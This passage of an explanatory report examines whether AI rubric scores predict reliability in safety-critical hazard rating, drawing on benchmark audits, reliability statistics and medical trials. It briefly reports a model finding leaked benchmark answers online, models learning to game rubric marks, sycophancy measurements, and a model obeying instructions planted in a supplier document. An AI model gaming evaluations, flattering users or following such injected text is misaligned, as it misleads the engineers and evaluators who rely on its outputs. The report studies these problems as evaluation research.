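Faulty references also account for a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose 5 of 100 references are wrong and the grader rejects every correct answer to those questions. A model that answers 60 per cent of the sound questions correctly has 38 real errors and 5 false ones, so 12 per cent of its failures are false. A better model that answers 98 per cent correctly has about 2 real errors and the same 5 false ones, so 72 per cent of its failures are false. A reference set that was good enough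 for weak models may therefore need another audit for strong ones.

The rates don't carry over. The 57.2 per cent applies to a very capable model's answers that were marked wrong on difficult physics questions. The models in SAFARI scored much lower on hazard ratings, and two engineers had agreed on about 90 per cent of its annotations, so faulty references probably explain a smaller share of those low scores.

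Engineers also can't always prove that a reference answer is wrong. A physicist can show that a printed tension is wrong by deriving it again, but no derivation can settle whether the steering hazard should be rated C2 or C3. An audit of engineering references therefore needs a separate category for defensible alternatives.

The direction of the fault also matters more in engineering. If the steering reference mistakenly said C2, response B would get a perfect score, and the gate would pass every ASIL C rating. An audit of rejected answers would miss B, which is another reason to check a sample of the accepted responses.

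The physics errors that remained after the audit are a good source of realistic planted faults. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. In some, it ignored a case that the question allowed, and in others it applied a valid result where its conditions didn't hold. A steering response could contain the same mistakes if it covered only dry roads or relied on test results from a lighter car.

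### An audit that barely changed the scores

Faulty test items don't always change the overall result. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI video generators simulate what happens when a robot takes a risky action. Each of the 909 cases combines a starting image with an instruction, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil. The video should show the consequence documented in an accident report or safety guide. The best system, Veo 3.1, showed the full sequence in only 13.3 per cent of cases, even when the researchers chose the best of eight videos.

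Three certified safety experts checked 300 of the cases against the source documents without seeing any videos. They answered three questions about each one:

| Question | Cases approved by a majority |
|---|---|
| Do the image and instruction contain enough information? | 92.7% |
| Is the expected outcome physically justified? | 91.0% |
| Is its severity right? | 88.0% |

Of the 300 cases, 251 passed on every question. Removing the other 49 changed each system's main score by at most 0.008 on a 0-to-1 scale and left the ranking unchanged.

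The audit covered only a third of the benchmark. If the other 609 cases have the same fault rate, about 100 more are faulty. If those resemble the 49 the audit found, removing them all would change a score by no more than about 0.03. The top two systems are 0.07 apart, so their ranking probably wouldn't change.

Two differences help explain why the physics scores changed so much more. First, Lai and colleagues chose cases to audit without regard to the results, while most of the physics audit covered rejected answers, where faulty references are more common. Second, the video systems failed most of the sound cases, so a faulty case usually added one more failure to many. The best models solved most of the sound physics questions, so faulty questions were the main cause of their failures.

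Lai and colleagues also checked whether a single reference outcome was too narrow. Among 1,385 videos that got zero for the outcome despite showing the right scene and action, 117 showed a different but plausible hazard. Accepting alternative outcomes in 180 cases did not reverse any ranking that the original marks could establish. Those 117 zeros were still debatable, though, which matters for a gate because it passes or fails each response individually.

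The three questions suit hazard ratings well. An engineer can check whether the description contains enough information to choose each class, whether the reference classes follow from it, and whether the severity is right. The loss-of-steering case from VTT would have failed the first check.

### Leaked answers and training to the rubric

A correct reference answer loses much of its value once a model has been trained on it. Bean and colleagues warn that contamination, in which test items or their answers get into a model's training data, is likely even when developers act in good faith.

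Anthropic, for example, first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles, but later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test set (*System Card*, 2025). The reported scores didn't depend on the leaked items because they came from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

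A model with web access can also find answers during the test. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online, Anthropic flagged 11 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic had to rerun the questions with the leaks blocked to learn that the effect was small. The model still answered eight of them correctly, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

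The steering hazard is a likely candidate for contamination, because SAE International's guidance on ISO 26262 includes example results for steering. A model may remember that unintended steering torque gets ASIL D. The designer can test this by changing the facts so that the familiar answer is wrong, for example by moving the car to an empty car park at 10 km/h. Suppose a model rates 46 of 50 familiar hazards correctly but 35 of 50 altered ones. The gap is 22 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 7 to 37. Engineers should also rate both sets to check whether the altered hazards are harder.

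Keeping some hazards private offers better protection but makes faults harder to find. The physics auditors couldn't check CritPt's official solutions because they had no access to them. A designer can publish a sample of the private items and let outside engineers inspect the rest in confidence.

Training on the rubric causes a different problem, because a model can learn what earns marks without memorising any test item. The steering rubric, for example, rewards responses that compare the driver's reaction time with the distance the car covers. After enough training, a model might write "33 metres in one second" in every analysis, including one for a car park, where a car at 10 km/h covers less than 3 metres in that time. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as measuring sticks that can also dominate the behaviour of the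 whole field, and training directly on rubric marks strengthens that influence. Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed benchmarks can also reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning. If the reference were C2, for example, training would teach the model to understate the hazard.

The designer can detect gains that are specific to the training rubric by keeping a second rubric out of training, one that covers different hazards and has criteria written by other engineers. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on both rubrics before training, then 0.90 on the training rubric and 0.74 on the other afterward. If the two rubrics are about equally difficult, most of the gain is specific to the training rubric, and 0.74 is the better estimate of the model's skill.

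## Whether the score predicts reliability in real use

A rubric score is usually an average over many answers, but an engineer who asks a model to rate a hazard gets only one. Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated number of uses, and it can be low even when the average score is high. If each rating has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, a hazard analysis with 50 ratings has a 22 per cent chance of containing no errors.

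The average also doesn't show how a model's failures are spread across hazards. Suppose models X and Y each rate ten hazards ten times, and each gets 90 of its 100 ratings right. X gets the same hazard wrong every time, while Y gets every hazard wrong once. If Y's errors are independent, running it three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate from 10 to about 3 per cent. Repeated runs wouldn't correct X's mistake, but engineers who knew about it could rate that type of hazard themselves.

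### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency directly by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each built from one seed question.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 per cent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. All five scored 100 per cent when one success in several attempts was enough, so they could answer the questions but did not do so every time. Gull and colleagues found a similar gap when they varied the numbers in engineering calculations.

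The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. This matters more to engineers who want a model to read drawings than to those using one for written hazard descriptions.

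Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE) shows how much scores vary between runs on longer engineering tasks. Han and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times on each of the 85 tasks in each of seven harnesses, for a total of 595 combinations of task and harness. The best and worst of the three runs differed by an average of 15.4 points out of 100, and by at least 30 points in 105 of the combinations.

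The overall scores barely changed between runs. In Claude Code, the three runs averaged 52.0, 49.3 and 50.6 per cent. This stability is expected from averaging. A mean gap of 15.4 points over three runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 points for a single task, and if the tasks vary independently, the average of 85 of them has a standard deviation of about 1 point. A company can therefore rely on the average when comparing models, but the quality of a single design it sends to a client depends on a single run.

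Choosing by the highest average can also mean getting more outright failures. Claude Opus 5.5 had its highest average in Claude Code, where 11 of its 255 runs scored zero. In OpenHands its average was 0.7 points lower, but only six runs scored zero. These counts are too small to rule out chance, but readers would not see the difference in a report that gave only the averages.

For the steering task, the designer can run each hazard several times and report the share that the model rated safely every time. A list of the hazards it sometimes failed on would separate errors like Y's from errors like X's.

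### How many clean tests a claim needs

Let p be the probability that a model gives a dangerously low rating. If the tests are independent, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p, the designer needs enough clean tests to bring this probability down to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

After n tests with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The earlier figures of 59 planted errors for a model judge and 29 drivers on a test track come from the same formula.

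| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Even a good model, with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 tests without a failure. A tester who keeps testing a bad model until it passes 299 times in a row will eventually get that result. The designer therefore has to set the number of tests and permitted failures in advance.

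The tests must also come from the operational profile, the mix of cases that the model will meet in service. If the test contains only motorway faults, 299 error-free results put no upper bound on the error rate at low speed. Three runs of 100 hazards provide less evidence than one run of 300 different hazards, because a model that rates a hazard correctly once will probably do so again. If the three runs on each hazard always succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 per cent instead of 1.

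Finally, the limit on the failure rate depends on how many failures the scorers notice. If they catch only 80 per cent of the dangerous ratings, 299 clean marks support a limit of 1 in 80, not 1 in 100.

### The targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for a safety function, such as an emergency shut-down, and SIL 4 is the strictest. The target is a probability of dangerous failure per demand for a function that acts only on demand, and a rate of dangerous failure per hour for one that runs continuously. The bands in the table come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* and an overview from the standard's publisher, IEC (2022). The amounts of failure-free operation come from *Practical Statistical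 Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) and are for the easiest value in each band, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 30 million |
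| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 300 million |

A single copy of a continuous SIL 4 function would have to run for about 34,000 years. In practice, the standard relies mostly on development methods. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that it doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the software's share of the target, and they know of very few projects that have done so. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

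A model that drafts hazard ratings has no SIL because it is not a safety function. Its mistakes could still weaken a safety function, since the ratings determine what later safety work has to achieve. The IEC overview cites a study of 34 incidents involving control systems, mostly in chemical plants and machinery, which found that the primary cause of 44 per cent was in the specification. A model that left out or underrated a hazard would cause this kind of failure.

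### What testing cannot show

Aircraft engineers faced the limits of testing decades before language models existed. The usual target for critical flight equipment is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

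*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to measure such rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

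Finding and fixing bugs takes too long to reach the required reliability, because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early and each further improvement takes longer. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had dropped steeply as testers removed its first few bugs, and extended the trend to the required level. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

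Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone should believe after a long period without failures. For an observer who starts with no other evidence, the probability that a system with t₀ clean hours will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50 per cent. To be confident of much more, the observer must already have good reasons to trust the system. A developer's record is a weak reason. If the developer's last ten products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the same kind of reasoning gives the next product an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the system itself.

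Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers could not validate the most demanding dependability targets before putting complex software into use, but they did not claim that every system has the same limit. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they object to readers who had attributed a fixed numerical limit to them. What testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They also report that some experts instead rejected probabilities for design faults altogether. They reply that people who disagree about which safety practices work best are disagreeing about how often accidents will happen, which is a question of probability.

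It is easier to run a large number of tests on a hazard-rating model than on a flight computer. Butler and Finelli allow for an exception when a system receives few inputs in service and testers can run it much faster than that. An engineer might request a few dozen hazard ratings a week, while a company could generate 30,000 in a day. Checking whether those ratings are right would take much longer. If a reliable reference answer takes an engineer half an hour, 30,000 of them would take nearly nine years. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar problem in ordinary software, where cheap computing made long tests possible but doubts remained about the test equipment and the answers it treats as correct.

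### Where the assumptions fail for language models

The formula works even though a language model may answer the same question differently each time, provided that each test is a fresh, random case and the probability of failure stays constant. Those conditions are hard to meet:

| Assumption | How it can fail in hazard rating | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are independent | Variants of one hazard share the same blind spot, and an agent may carry notes from one job to the next | Count distinct hazards and clear the agent's memory |
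| The cases match future use | Engineers reword the prompt, and new vehicles bring new hazards | Draw cases at random from recent projects and repeat the test |
| The failure rate is constant | The developer updates the model, or the company changes its tools | Fix the versions and test again after a change |
| Scorers notice every failure | Reference answers contain mistakes, and model judges miss errors | Have engineers check a sample of the passes, and adjust the bound |

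Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the tested one, because a tiny difference can matter. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs, which never appears in past records. If that combination occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same. Similarly, a language model might behave well until a supplier's document contains text that it treats as an instruction.

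They doubt that anyone could meet this condition for an operating system, since the exact sequence of inputs between switching on and switching off almost never recurs. The condition is stricter than sampling requires. Pollsters can estimate how a country will vote without interviewing everyone, and a random sample of future hazards would support a bound even if none of them came up again. The practical difficulty is that test cases come from the past, and nobody can sample the hazards of a car that doesn't exist yet.

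Some dependencies go unnoticed until someone tests for them. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not rely on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Assessors could test the steering task in a similar way by removing or changing one element at a time, such as a worked example in the prompt or the tool that opens the specification, and seeing whether the ratings get worse.

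### Evidence from real use

No published study appears to have compared AI models' rubric scores on safety-critical engineering tasks with the errors the models later made in service. In the closest engineering studies, Seegers and colleagues tested their system on past truck failures, and Chang and colleagues compared scores with air traffic controllers' opinions.

Researchers have more often tested whether one benchmark predicts another. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard covering 421 configurations of AI models and 12 benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid professional work. Among the 96 configurations with a full set of scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and these four did not form a separate group. A profile of several abilities predicted a missing score on one of the four slightly better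 than a single general index did under some statistical methods, but worse under others.

These high correlations don't show whether the economic benchmarks predict how well models do paid work, because Zhu had no outcomes from outside the leaderboard. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main underlying factor, so a new rubric could appear to predict success in real use merely because newer models generally perform better. Such a rubric would add no information beyond general indicators of ability, and would therefore lack what *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on tests of common sense, calls incremental validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* also describes the link between academic benchmark scores and practical usefulness as relatively unmapped.

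Trials in medicine have tested whether people using a model perform as well as the model does alone, although this is evidence from another field and most of the participants had no professional training. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to get help from one of three language models or from any source they would normally use at home. Each person read a medical scenario, listed the conditions that might explain it and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

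| | A relevant condition identified | Best course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used a model were worse at identifying conditions than those without one, and no better at choosing what to do. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers examined, the user's first message left out details the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, so users also had to pick out the right ones.

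Tests without people did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and these scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. When language models played the patients, they did better than real users, and their results correlated only weakly with the real users' results.

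The models in that trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Engineers should also know which details matter. A smaller trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, supports that idea. Among its 68 participants, those with access to a language model correctly diagnosed 77.5 per cent of cases, against 32.4 per cent for those without. For one rare disease, 85.3 per cent of students with a model made the correct diagnosis, and none of those without one did.

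Training doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which a language model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the professionals using it. The medical evidence shows that the gap between score and real use can be large in either direction, so someone has to measure it with the intended users instead of applying a fixed discount.

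### Tools, reviewers and updates

Companies rarely use a model exactly as its evaluators did. They may split a hazard analysis among several agents or ask for the answer in a different form. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how much such changes affect benchmarks for properties such as bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones changed the models' measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because software scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judge scored the open-ended ones.

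Two of three common ways of organising agents made little difference to measured safety on average. The third, which split each question into parts for several agents, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because most of the agents never received the answer options. Some changes were much larger than the averages. On the same questions about sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. These tests didn't cover engineering, so the figures don't carry over, but a hazard analysis could also lose information when it is split among agents. If one agent extracts the motor torque and another rates controllability, the second may never be told that two documents give different values for the torque.

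Reliability in use also depends on reviewers, who may trust fluent answers too readily. Suppose a model understates 5 per cent of hazards and reviewing engineers catch 80 per cent of those errors, so 1 per cent of the ratings remain dangerously low. A newer model understates only 2 per cent, but its explanations are so persuasive that the engineers catch only 40 per cent of its errors, leaving 1.2 per cent. The newer model deserves its better score, but the company's hazard analyses have become slightly worse. In the medical trial, two users explained their choices by treating the model like a person, one of them because it had seemed confident.

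The reviewers may also find the model's worst errors hardest to catch. Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in programs written by independent teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If an unusual driving situation misleads the model, it may also mislead the engineer. A catch rate measured on simple planted errors would then overstate how often reviewers catch real ones.

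Finally, an update can make earlier evidence of reliability invalid. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair to a program can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. The only direct way to regain confidence is another long period without failures. An update to a language model may change its behaviour on every task at once.

Tetteh and colleagues' hazard-analysis tool records the model version and settings for each run, along with digital fingerprints of the system description and the governing rules, so that unannounced changes can be detected. The tool will not produce a PDF or send an email while its automatic checks show errors, unless an engineer writes down a reason for overriding them. The team's own results show why such records matter. In an early run, stronger rules appeared to make the tool cover more of its safety principles,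 but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

### A study that would test the prediction

A car manufacturer or a group of suppliers could test whether the steering rubric predicts errors in practice. Accidents are too rare to serve as the outcome. A more practical one is the share of ratings that an independent panel later finds to be too low. The study could run as follows:

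1. Choose at least ten combinations of model, prompt and tools, including some that would fail any sensible pass mark. Fix their versions.
2. Score each combination with the rubric, and record its release date and general benchmark results. Publish the predictions before collecting any outcomes.
3. Assign hazards from current projects to the combinations at random. The cars' real safety analyses continue without the models' drafts.
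4. Have engineers review the drafts as they would at work, and save each rating before and after the review.
5. Give the final ratings to a panel of senior engineers who don't know which combination produced them. Include ratings that engineers made without a model.
6. Test whether the rubric predicts the remaining errors better than release date and general benchmark results do.

Including weak models matters because companies tend to use only those that score well. If all the scores lie between 0.85 and 0.90, even a useful rubric will show little correlation with the outcome. Keeping the drafts out of the real analyses protects drivers, but engineers may read the drafts less carefully if they know the review has no consequences.

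Ten combinations are enough to detect only a strong relationship. A correlation of 0.6 between score and outcome would have a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. The study should therefore also compare individual drafts. If 6 per cent of low-scoring drafts and 2 per cent of high-scoring ones end up with a dangerous rating after review, about 370 drafts in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The panel can also make mistakes, so its members should mark some hazards independently. Track tests could settle the controllability class for a few of these hazards.

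### Setting a pass mark in the meantime

Until someone runs such a study, a pass mark rests on expert judgement. Examination boards often use the Angoff method, in which experts estimate the probability that a candidate who is only just good enough to pass would answer each question correctly. The average of their estimates becomes the pass mark.

For the steering task, the engineers would imagine a model whose drafts are only just worth reviewing. With four equally weighted criteria, their estimates might be:

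| Criterion | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 | Engineer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates controllability as C3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Takes no credit for safety mechanisms inside the steering system | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Compares the reaction time with the distance covered | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Mentions the wet road | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| **Pass mark** | **0.79** | **0.81** | **0.80** | **0.80** |

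The engineers usually discuss large differences and then estimate again. Here their estimates for the reaction time and the wet road differ by 0.2, even though their overall pass marks are almost the same.

The method makes the reasons for a pass mark visible, but it is better suited to assessing people than models. Few engineers have seen the work of a language model that is just good enough, whereas an experienced examiner has seen many students at that level. A model that handles a difficult conflict between documents may also still get a simple class wrong. Showing the engineers real drafts of varying quality before they estimate would help.

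The score's uncertainty also matters. If a model averages 0.83 with a standard error of 0.02, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is just below 0.80, so the designer can't yet be confident that the model passes.

An average of 0.80 also permits many dangerous ratings, so the gate needs a separate limit on them, which the designer can derive from their consequences. Suppose the company will accept at most one dangerously low rating in 1,000 after review. If tests show that its engineers catch 90 per cent of these errors, the model may make one such error in 100 ratings, and demonstrating that it meets this limit takes 299 error-free tests. If the engineers catch only half, the limit is one in 500, which takes 1,497 error-free tests to demonstrate. Measuring how many errors the engineers catch may therefore be an easier way to strengthen the evidence than testing the model further.

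### The score within a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A rubric score can support one claim in a safety case, such as that the model understates fewer than one in 100 steering hazards of the kinds tested. The safety case also needs separate evidence that reviewers catch most of the remaining errors, that the company controls updates and that the test cases resemble its projects. If the safety case relies on failure-free tests, Ladkin and Littlewood would also require it to document why the statistical assumptions hold, including the assumption that the tests detected every failure.

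The case should also cover the possibility that its main claim is wrong. Strigini (2025) explains why regulators like to see a weaker backup claim that rests on separate facts. Suppose the engineers are 95 per cent sure that the model understates at most one hazard in 100. If the claim is false, they know nothing about the failure rate, and in the worst case every rating is too low. The probability of a dangerous rating could then be as high as

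0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

or about 6 per cent. Now suppose a separate check by software guarantees that no more than one rating in ten can be too low, whatever the model does. The worst case falls to

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0145

or about 1.5 per cent. The backup claim is ten times weaker than the main one, but it removes three-quarters of the risk in this calculation. It helps only if the check doesn't share the model's mistakes, which rules out a second language model that tends to misread the same situations.

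Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could start with less demanding requirements, provided that people decide openly how much risk is acceptable and don't claim more than the technical evidence supports. A manufacturer could begin by having the model draft ratings for cases that engineers have already rated independently, then let it produce first drafts for full review. If each rating counts as one unit of use, the formula for failure-free operation gives a rough guide to how quickly to expand the model's role. After 1,000 ratings without a dangerous error, the chance that the next 100 will also have none is 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 91 per cent, and the chance for the next 1,000 is 50 per cent. If the developer replaces the model, the count starts again.
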